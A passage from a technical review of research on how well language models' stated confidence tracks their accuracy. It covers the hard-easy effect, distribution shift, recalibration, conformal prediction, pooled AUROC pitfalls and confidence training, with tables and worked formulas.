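| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.941 | 59.9% | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 0.996 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0% |

Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed as questions got harder. GPT-4o was only slightly overconfident on average because its underconfidence on easy questions partly canceled its overconfidence on hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slope typical of the reasoning models, and without it the chat models' average slope would be 0.84.

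The last column shows a possible flaw in the comparison. The life tables are public, and an AI judge found that several reasoning models often used specific values from them. When the researchers removed every response with any sign of recall, the average slopes barely changed (0.197 and 0.728), but three of the five reasoning models had fewer than 50 responses left. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence. It almost never showed strong signs of recall, and its slope on the 692 remaining responses was 0.177.

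### Hard questions that look ordinary

LifeEval is unusual because the prompt shows how hard each question is before any attempt to solve it. For example, guessing an age at death to within one year is harder than guessing it to within twenty.

The other question sets are closer to normal use. Across the whole study, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were mostly underconfident on school-level science and reading questions, and many were very overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 97.3% of the science questions right with a mean confidence of 92.5%, and 41.9% of the 86 logic puzzles right with a mean confidence of 80.9%. Its confidence fell about a fifth as much as its accuracy, compared with about four fifths as much on LifeEval. GPT-4o's k was also lower here (0.1, against 0.4 on LifeEval),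 while Claude Haiku 3's was higher (0.26, against almost zero). A model's k on LifeEval is therefore a poor guide to how its confidence will respond to difficulty elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3 and the two Gemini models solved at least 95% of the puzzles, so their results don't show how their confidence changes when accuracy falls.

### Asking for confidence before the answer

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen et al., 2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on science questions at high school, college and expert level. The models' confidence changed less with difficulty than that of people in Moore and Healy's earlier study, although those people answered different questions. When GPT-4o gave its confidence along with its answer, its expected calibration error in chemistry rose from 12.5% at high school level, where it got 79% of questions right, to 48.5%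 at expert level, where it got 35% right.

The team's remedy, answer-free confidence estimation, uses separate prompts for confidence and answers. The model first estimates how many of ten questions it can answer correctly, then answers them. This cut GPT-4o's ECE in expert chemistry to 16.1%. On 100 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o's mean confidence was 87% and its accuracy 31% when it gave both in one response. With separate prompts, its mean confidence was 25% and its accuracy 36%. The paper reports an ECE of 6% for the separate prompts, which must be a mistake, because ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, here 11 points.

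GPT-4o's estimates followed its accuracy more closely under the new method. For the other two models, confidence mainly shifted downwards and still varied little with difficulty. That shift improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones. In college biology, where Llama got about 90% right, its ECE rose from 1.4% to 17.1%. The method also produces one number for ten questions, so a reviewer cannot use it to decide which of the ten answers to check.

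Results from newer models give less support for asking about confidence before the model answers. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how confident they were of answering a single question correctly, had them answer it, then showed them the answer and asked again. GPT-5.4's ECE on logic puzzles fell from 0.483 before answering to 0.286 afterwards. Claude's AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.500, no better than guessing, to 0.791. The main exception was Claude on logic puzzles, where the earlier estimates were better on both measures (ECE of 0.341 against 0.472, and AUROC of 0.767 against 0.695).

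On programming tasks, the evidence leans slightly the other way. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the chance of success on 100 substantial software changes, either before the work began or after seeing the finished code. The earlier estimates had a slightly higher AUROC for every model (0.64 against 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, for example), but no difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking code made the models more confident. Both kinds of estimate were far too high. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but its average estimate was 99% before the work and 77% after.

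Asking a model for its confidence before it answers probably helps most when writing the answer would raise its confidence without giving it useful evidence. This may happen with code that is tidy but wrong, whereas a worked solution to a mathematics problem may expose a mistake.

### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer. The answer appeared either in the model's earlier turn or in the user's message, with almost identical wording. They did this for all four options of each question, so the model had not chosen most of the answers presented as its own.

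Models were more confident in answers they appeared to have given than in answers the user supplied, whichever way confidence was measured. The average increase was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage, and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". Because only one option can be right, a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answers, and from 198% to 315% when the model appeared to have given them. GPT-5.2, the one proprietary model in the study, showed the same bias, with increases of 8 to 22 points.

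One simple proposed fix is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it, then ask the model for its confidence. This lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in nearly every comparison, though how much varied greatly between models.

The bias could contribute to the hard-easy effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the bias was strongest for wrong answers that the models rated close to zero when a user supplied them. Models give more wrong answers on harder questions, so the bias may inflate their confidence more on average. This is a guess, because the study did not compare easy and hard questions.

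Models' bias toward their own work doesn't explain all of their overconfidence either. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than other models' code, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident regardless of which model had written the code. Asking the models to look for bugs first reduced overconfidence. GPT lowered its estimates almost equally for working and failing code, so a simple recalibration would have worked better. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failing code, but the difference was not statistically significant.

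### Evidence that confidence tracks errors well

*Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) reports much more encouraging results. It gave 20 models 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five Brazilian university entrance exams and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. More than 90% of the answers with the highest stated confidence were correct, and accuracy fell steadily as confidence fell. The models also stated less confidence on questions they rated as harder.

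The exams varied in difficulty, with average accuracy of 86.2% on ENEM, the national exam, and 61.4% on the entrance exam for IME, a military engineering institute. But Godoy does not report confidence separately for each exam, so the study cannot show whether overconfidence was greater on the harder exams. Godoy also reports no ECE or AUROC, and the models may have seen some of these public exams in training.

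Godoy's main finding is about error discrimination, so it is compatible with a hard-easy effect.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, offer stronger evidence of good calibration, because they wrote 200 new questions and kept them private. The two best of their 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the one person who took the test (0.105). Guessing at random among four options with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

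Five models did worse than that random baseline. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on questions about the exact wording of well-known books. Yet it was slightly underconfident on questions that only an eyewitness could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

### Tests of late-2026 models

The hard-easy effect persists in recent models, though for some it now appears as underconfidence that shrinks on harder questions. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about land change in satellite records. Some required a calculation from recorded variables, and harder ones required making a map. The last column below is the fall in confidence divided by the fall in accuracy. It is approximate because the published confidences have only two decimal places.

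| Model | Calculation: confidence / accuracy | Mapping: confidence / accuracy | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% / 94.9% | 82% / 87.4% | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88% / 93.9% | 77% / 80.4% | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78% / 79.2% | 55% / 51.4% | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% / 94.2% | 63% / 78.8% | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% / 95.9% | 62% / 77.9% | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% / 85.0% | 45% / 60.0% | 0.7 |
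| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% / 91.8% | 91% / 66.1% | 0.1 |

All seven models' confidence fell less than their accuracy did between the calculations and the maps. But the Claude models were so underconfident on the calculations that they remained underconfident on the maps. Gemini 3 Flash went from 2 points overconfident to 25 points overconfident.

Some models also report suitably low confidence on tasks where they usually fail. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), models tried to name the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 27.0% of the time with a mean confidence of 17.5%, and only 0.3% of its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. Two Gemini 4 models were overconfident by 6 to 8 percentage points. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right only about 5% of the time, with a mean confidence of 43%.

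Models can be very overconfident even when their confidence falls appropriately as tasks get harder. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three open-weight models to predict their success on command-line tasks before attempting them. Between an easier and a harder benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell from 42.0% to 21.6%, and its overconfidence rose from 38 to 41 percentage points. Its predicted success rate therefore fell about 85% as much as its actual success rate, but was far too high on both benchmarks. The proportion was similar for GLM-5.2, the strongest of the three, but its overconfidence was 13 points on the easier benchmark and 15 on the harder one.

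Research mathematics provides the hardest test so far. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and estimate that chance for each one. After the team removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved nine (10.3%).

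| Estimated chance | Conjectures | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The estimates were still informative (AUROC 0.714), though this figure is based on only nine successes. Part of the overconfidence probably comes from how the model chose the problems. If its estimates contain error, a list of problems rated above 50% will include many that it rated too highly by chance. The study also doesn't show what confidence the model would have stated on problems it left off the list.

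### What separates the cases

Differences between models only partly explain these results. GPT-6 Sol was slightly underconfident on both kinds of satellite question, but in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), it gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 88% of its judgements about whether text contained fabricated claims, and these judgements included 69% of its errors. In that study, calibration depended more on the dataset than on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol shows a similar contrast. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that its confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy when it judged whether portraits were AI-generated. On open conjectures, however, the Ultra version overestimated its chances by 51 points.

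A plausible explanation is that models adjust their confidence best when the difficulty is apparent from the question. LifeEval questions include the margin of error, and a question about a kiosk in Madrid is plainly one that few people could answer. By contrast, a logic puzzle or a conjecture can look tractable until an attempt fails. Khaitan and colleagues noticed that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a full proof.

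Results from document searches also fit this explanation. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on financial questions that required two to five linked look-ups, without telling them how many. When the files also contained irrelevant documents, accuracy was 92–100% with two look-ups and 38–71% with five. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The study had only 41 questions, and an audit found that several of its conclusions depended on how the answers were graded.

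The explanation does not fit every model, since Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed with LifeEval's stated margins. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by comparing equally hard questions with and without a visible sign of difficulty.

Other confidence signals may reflect difficulty that isn't visible in the question. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defined a mathematics problem's difficulty for one model as the share of seven other models that failed it. Difficulty correlated at about 0.54 with how often rewording the problem changed the model's answer and about 0.51 with how much its answers varied across repeated attempts, but only about 0.25 with the average uncertainty of its token probabilities.

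The link with rewording was almost as strong (0.49) among problems the model answered correctly, so a reviewer who used this signal would also spend time on correct answers to hard problems.

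## Whether confidence still separates right from wrong answers after a distribution shift

When a model's average confidence falls on harder questions, a reviewer can expect more errors, but the fall doesn't help to find them. Finding them depends on error discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This ability may be lost under a distribution shift, when the new questions differ from those the confidence signal was fitted on. Calibration usually gets worse under shift. Error discrimination usually weakens too, but by widely varying amounts, and a common way of measuring it can hide the loss.

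### The classical results

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran an early large comparison of confidence methods under distribution shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained image classifiers on clean pictures, then tested them on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. With every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased.

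One of the methods was temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration. It divides the model's raw score z_k for each possible answer by a single number T before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and the analyst chooses the T that best fits a sample of checked answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, temperature scaling cut the median ECE across all distortions from 0.127 to 0.049. In the worst quarter of cases, however, ECE was still at least 0.180. The same cutoff was 0.110 for an ensemble that averaged the predictions of ten separately trained models. On advertising data with scrambled categories, temperature scaling did slightly worse than no recalibration, with a median ECE of 0.113 compared with 0.097.

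Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied how shift affects a confidence threshold. They trained a model on questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an equal mix of similar questions and questions from another dataset. When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. A single threshold therefore accepted too many answers to unfamiliar questions. To keep the accepted answers 80% accurate, the system could accept only 48.2% of all its answers. A small classifier that predicted the model's errors raised this to 56.1%, and ranking every right answer above every wrong one would have allowed 74.9%.

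The classifier had almost no advantage when all the test questions were of one kind. Kamath and colleagues point out that a model can be badly calibrated in a new domain and still rank its answers there well. Confidence ranks answers less well when domains are mixed, because the same confidence then corresponds to different levels of accuracy in different domains.

### What later studies found

Later work shows that confidence can also become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones within the new domain. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that pick out names in financial text. An encoder, a model that labels text without generating any, detected its own errors with an AUROC of 0.922 on familiar documents, but only 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. A small generative model scored lower on familiar documents, at 0.801, but higher on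 news (0.690) and tweets (0.721). Agreement among the generative model's sampled answers was still an imperfect signal in the new domains, because the model sometimes gave the same wrong answer repeatedly.

Probes can lose even more of their ability to separate right from wrong answers. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trained probes on a model's activations to predict whether its verdicts on computer programs were right. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe had an AUROC of 0.699 on the benchmark that supplied its training data and 0.480 on a second benchmark, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained on the second benchmark reached 0.639 there, so the activations contained useful information that the first probe missed.

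A change of programming language did less damage. The probe's average AUROC fell from 0.761 to 0.668, while that of the model's own confidence stayed at about 0.64. The probe lost more because it started higher, and it remained slightly better. Whether a fitted signal is worth using after a shift therefore depends on the shift. The value of training a model to report its confidence also depends on the shift, though *CALIBER* (2026) found that such training can improve calibration on new datasets.

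### Why recalibration fails on harder tasks

Recalibration can make confidence less accurate if answers with the same confidence are right more or less often on the new task than in the sample used for recalibration. A rule fitted to the familiar questions of Kamath and colleagues would raise a confidence score from 0.6 to 0.8. On the unfamiliar questions, 45% of answers with a confidence of 0.6 were correct, so the rule would increase the error from 15 percentage points to 35.

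Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found that a correction fitted to one dataset can either worsen or improve calibration on another. Their method samples two answers to each question and recalibrates confidence to predict whether they agree, so it needs no checked answers. When they fitted it to one mathematics dataset and used it on another, the average ECE of token probabilities rose from 0.101 to 0.140. When they transferred it between datasets of factual and science questions, the average fell from 0.290 to 0.180. Finding out whether an old correction helps on a new task requires checked answers from that task.

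Zollo and colleagues got a lower expected calibration error (0.095 on mathematics and 0.157 on the other questions) when they first trained a new score on the model's activations and then recalibrated it. Agreement among 100 sampled answers, which needs no fitting, had the lowest error of all (0.035 and 0.141) but took much more computation.

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee where recalibration offers a corrected number. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. With multiple-choice questions, it can work like this:

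1. For each checked question, compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer.
2. Find the threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. On a new question, keep every answer whose score (1 minus its probability) is at or below the threshold.

An expert could then review only the questions where more than one answer remains. This guarantee, like the one from Jung and colleagues' threshold procedure, assumes that the new questions come from the same distribution as the checked ones. If the new questions are harder, the model tends to give the right answers lower probabilities, so more than 10% of those answers fall outside the set.

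One remedy is to give more weight to checked questions that resemble the new ones. The appropriate weight for a question x is the density ratio, which is how common such questions are in the new task relative to the checked sample:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

This assumes that the checked sample includes questions like the new ones (overlap) and that the relationship between a question and its correct answer has not changed.

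For example, suppose an analyst has checked 1,000 questions, of which only ten are hard, and 90% of the new questions are hard. Each hard checked question gets a weight of 0.9/0.01 = 90, and each easy one gets about 0.1. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted questions that would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 12$$

The 1,000 checked questions now carry about as much information as 12 would. With five hard questions in the sample instead of ten, the method would keep every possible answer to a hard question. Conformal prediction reserves some weight for the possibility that the new question has a worse score than any in the sample. For a hard question, this reserve would be 180 out of a total of 1,180, or 15%, which is more than the 10% chance of missing the right answer that the analyst allowed. The guarantee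 would still hold, but the set would be useless. With no hard questions in the sample, the ratio for a hard question would be undefined.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to keep the sets informative. The method converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. The classifier's probabilities are used to estimate the density ratio. An extreme ratio on a new question could make the set include every answer, so by default the method sets the reserve to the largest weight among the checked questions.

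The study tested 16 open-weight models on 17 subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for 272 ordered pairs, with the goal of producing sets of answers that include the right one 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction missed this target on some pairs for every model, and on more than half the pairs for several models. The new method raised the median coverage (how often the set contains the right answer) for all 16 models and made the sets only modestly larger. It helped most where ordinary conformal prediction had fallen furthest short.

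This is good evidence about changes of subject, but it may not apply to changes of difficulty. Embeddings mostly capture topic and meaning, so a hard algebra problem can have a similar embedding to an easy one. The method also needs a batch of the new questions in advance, though not their answers.

There is also a problem with the default reserve when the old and new questions barely overlap. Lin and colleagues write that the method becomes more conservative when all the checked questions have low weights. But if all n weights have the same small value w, the reserve's share is

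$$\frac{w}{nw + w} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

which is the same as in ordinary conformal prediction. The method would then return the ordinary threshold, with no warning that the checked questions are irrelevant. Their theorems do allow for this, because the coverage they guarantee falls as the scores on old and new questions diverge. Measuring that divergence, however, requires correct answers to the new questions.

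### Two studies with opposite results

Because recalibration depends so heavily on similar data, whether confidence stays useful on harder tasks depends largely on whether it still ranks right answers above wrong ones. Two studies from 2026 reached very different conclusions about whether it does.

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) studied guardrails, which are models that flag harmful or manipulative input to an AI system. They trained separate models to score how likely a guardrail's decision was to be correct, using 12 datasets for training and a thirteenth for testing, with each of the 13 held out in turn. The scores were poorly calibrated for all three guardrails and all five kinds of predictor, with ECE between 0.206 and 0.354 when averaged over the held-out datasets. They still separated right from wrong decisions to varying degrees, with average AUROC between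 0.55 and 0.78. With the best pairing of guardrail and predictor, the guardrail was about 37 percentage points more accurate on the highest-scoring fifth of decisions than on the lowest-scoring fifth. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to rank decisions, not to estimate accuracy.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about models that classify satellite and aerial images. They fitted a simple classifier on top of each of 16 pretrained image models and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. As the corruption grew, the accuracy gained by dropping the least confident 10% of predictions shrank to zero. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not improve calibration either. For the models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, average expected calibration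 error (ECE) under moderate cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

Part of the contrast comes from the measure. If a model's accuracy is a, dropping the worst 10% of its predictions can raise accuracy by at most a/9, so the possible gain shrinks as accuracy falls. Lehmann and colleagues also report the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all cut-offs, minus the same average for a perfect ranking. For a random ranking it is approximately −a ln a. The last two columns below are calculated from the published average accuracies.

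| Cloud | Accuracy | Excess area | Excess area for a random ranking | Largest possible gain from dropping 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.038 | 0.146 | 9.3 points |
| Moderate | 34% | 0.187 | 0.367 | 3.8 points |
| Heaviest | 15% | 0.201 | 0.285 | 1.7 points |

Ranking answers by confidence closes about 74% of the gap between a random and a perfect ranking on clean images, about 49% under moderate cloud, and about 29% under the heaviest cloud. These figures are rough and probably somewhat too high, because they use accuracies averaged over models and datasets. They suggest that confidence separates right from wrong answers much less well under heavy cloud, but still does so to some extent, even where dropping 10% of predictions hardly helped.

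The remaining difference has several plausible causes. One is that heavy cloud can remove the information any classifier would need, whereas the guardrails still made the right decision 58–69% of the time on average. Another is that the guardrail predictors were trained on errors from a dozen varied datasets, while the image classifiers were trained only on clean images. Kamath and colleagues tested this second factor directly and found that varied training data helped a little. Their error classifier let the system accept 53.7% of answers when it was trained only on familiar questions, and 56.1% when half its training questions came from another unfamiliar dataset.

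Lehmann and colleagues suggest a third cause. Corruption changed the internal representations of models pretrained on satellite or aerial images less than those of models pretrained on everyday photographs, so the classifier on top may have received little sign that anything was wrong. In the satellite and aerial models, 14% of predictions were wrong, had a confidence above 0.9 and came from images whose representation had moved more than most, compared with 6% in the models pretrained on everyday photographs. This evidence is correlational, and one model, Panopticon, had stable representations but was the least overconfident by this measure.

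No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. A model's accuracy after the shift probably matters, because there are many more right answers for confidence to rank above wrong ones when the model still succeeds half the time than when it almost always fails.

Even in the encouraging result, the best guardrail predictors could accept only 24–36% of decisions while keeping errors among accepted decisions at or below 10%. Faulkner and colleagues calculated these shares after pooling all 13 datasets, so some of the benefit may come from recognising which datasets were hard for the guardrail.

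### How pooled scores mislead

Pooling easy and hard questions can make confidence look far more discriminating than it is. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, gets 90 right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. It then answers 100 hard questions, gets 30 right and gives every answer 0.6. Within each set all the confidences are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. Over all 200 questions, the pairs of a right and a wrong answer are as follows:

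| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy set | Hard set | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | Right answer has higher confidence |
| Easy set | Easy set | 90 × 10 = 900 | Tie |
| Hard set | Hard set | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | Tie |
| Hard set | Easy set | 30 × 10 = 300 | Wrong answer has higher confidence |

Counting each tie as half a win gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{6{,}300 + \tfrac{1}{2}(900 + 2{,}100)}{9{,}600} \approx 0.81$$

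This score has some use, because an expert who reviews the 100 answers with the lowest confidence will find 70 of the 80 errors. But on a task with only hard questions, reviewing the half with the lowest confidence will find only half the errors on average.

The pooled AUROC can also fall sharply when the AUROC within each set stays the same. If the model were overconfident on the hard questions and gave every answer to them a confidence of 0.95, the pooled AUROC would fall from 0.81 to 0.19. Kamath and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with mixed domains.

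In real comparisons too, a confidence measure that does better on every dataset can do worse on a mixture of them. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reanalysed 35 confidence measures for one language model on four datasets. In 238 pairs of measures, one measure did better both overall and on each dataset, but in 62 of these pairs the other did better on some mixture of the datasets. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates such reversals to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

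Averages over subjects can hide the subjects where confidence is less informative. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 models on MMLU and found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers best on applied professional knowledge and worst on formal reasoning and natural science. It recommends checking how well confidence does this on the type of content a system will handle.

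When a model answers each question several times, a pooled AUROC can mostly reflect differences between questions rather than between answers to the same question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), about 99% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer came from different questions. One signal based on token scores ranked the right answer higher in 80.1% of those pairs, but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC of 0.799 almost entirely reflected the first figure. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) adds that a study that samples only one answer per question has no same-question pairs. Even a very high AUROC might then come from a score that measures only the difficulty of the question.

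A difficulty score can still help a reviewer who sees one answer per question, if it separates easier questions from harder ones within the new task. Tests of confidence on harder tasks should therefore report AUROC separately for each group of questions of similar difficulty.

### Whether models know their own weaknesses

If confidence mostly reflects how difficult a question is, it may provide little information about the model reporting it. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, using 20 models and six sets of questions on facts, law, mathematics and scientific code. They asked each model whether it could solve each question, then compared its reply with its performance.

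One study tested, for every pair of models, whether each model did better than the other on the questions where it was more confident. A correlation of 1 would mean that differences in confidence matched differences in performance perfectly. The average was 0.037 on factual questions, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on a set of easier mathematics problems. Among models with similar overall accuracy, the correlation vanished except on the easier mathematics. A model's confidence predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted its own.

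The models' combined judgement was often more useful than a single model's own. For seven combinations of model and question set, Moran and Whiting asked the model the same question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. They compared this with the average of one reply from each model. The average had the higher AUROC in six cases, including 0.742 against 0.630 for GPT-4o on mathematics, and almost tied in the seventh. Some of this advantage may come from different models' mistakes cancelling out in the average.

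The shared estimate of difficulty predicted performance less well on questions that divided the models, where a reviewer would need it most. Across all the factual questions, its correlation with how well the models did was 0.591. Among only those on which the models differed in both confidence and performance, the correlation was 0.230. On the easier mathematics, the same restriction lowered it from 0.209 to zero. Much of the apparent self-knowledge therefore came from questions that almost every model could answer or almost none could.

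The easier mathematics problems were an exception to the pairwise result because models trained to reason often solved the problem while deciding whether they could. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge because they wanted to measure whether a model can judge its abilities without using them. The distinction matters less for review. The exception is consistent with Kale's finding that Claude judged its success on mathematics better after attempting the problem.

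The models' written reasoning also contained information that was missing from their replies. On three of the six question sets, a simple classifier that counted features of the reasoning, such as hedging words and signs of being stuck, predicted success better than the model's repeated replies. On legal questions, the classifier's AUROC was 0.788, compared with 0.474 for the repeated replies.

The study asked for yes-or-no judgements about ability before the model answered, so it did not test confidence in a finished answer. Its results are strong evidence against relying on a model's advance estimate to find its particular weaknesses, but agreement among sampled answers, or a probe applied to the completed answer, could still contain information specific to that model.

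## What models learn when they are trained to report confidence

Training a model to report its confidence usually makes that confidence far better calibrated on questions like those in the training data, but the gains are smaller on unfamiliar questions. There is also good evidence, at least for small models, that trained confidence on unfamiliar questions mainly reflects how strongly the model favours one answer, whether or not that answer is right.

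Transfer matters because training a model to report confidence requires questions whose answers someone can check. To get useful confidence reports on problems that nobody can check yet, developers have to train the model on checkable ones and hope that what it learns carries over.

Two papers from 2022 gave early evidence that some of what models learn from this training carries over to other tasks. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. Its stated confidence remained moderately calibrated on kinds of arithmetic absent from its training data. Kadavath and colleagues used trivia questions to train models to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question. These predictions stayed informative on other tasks but were poorly calibrated there.

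A model could learn at least two things from this kind of training. It could learn which questions it tends to get wrong, or to report how undecided it is between possible answers. Models tend to be more decided when they are right, so the two often lead to similar confidence reports. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would report low confidence if it had learned the first and high confidence if it had learned the second.

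### Tracking accuracy and tracking consistency

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two. They trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, and answered without written reasoning.

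With multiple-choice questions, researchers can read off a model's probability for each option instead of sampling many answers. Yax and colleagues defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. They defined consistency as how concentrated the probabilities are, regardless of which option is correct:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j$$

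Here p_j is the probability of option j, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one, so it is closely related to sampling agreement.

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A model that has learned to report consistency will therefore report the same confidence in both cases.

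The researchers added a small set of weights to each model and attached a probe to its final layer. They trained the weights and the probe to predict the original model's accuracy, then tested them on held-out topics. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Some of this gain may come from replacing stated confidence with a probe.

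On held-out medical topics such as ophthalmology, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with the model's consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Confidence was far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess among four options, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

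Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). This is probably because the held-out arithmetic questions closely resembled the training questions. The held-out questions were all multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training data included multiplications by longer numbers as well as one-digit additions and subtractions.

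To test this explanation, the team ran every trained model on every dataset. For models trained on arithmetic, confidence on arithmetic questions still correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency, by 0.23. On academic and medical questions, the same models' confidence correlated more strongly with consistency, by 0.14. For models trained on academic or medical questions, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency on all the datasets, by 0.13 on average. The pattern also held for individual questions. The less a question resembled the nearest training questions, the closer the model's confidence was to its consistency rather than its accuracy.

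Models learned to track consistency early in training. They learned their accuracy on individual training questions only later, and on academic and medical questions this did not carry over to held-out topics. Yax and colleagues compare this later learning to that of an outside observer who has watched the model answer many questions and remembers which ones it got wrong.

Consistency is easy to compute from a model's output probabilities, so a probe on the final layer might be reading it from them. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. The models still tracked consistency, so information about it is present well before the final layers, but the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared (0.02).

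Yax and colleagues argue that consistency may be the best general signal available to a model. Because training text contains errors, a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with no internal signal to tell them apart. They cite a similar finding by Caziot and Mamassian (2021), in *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, that people's confidence in what they saw followed the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

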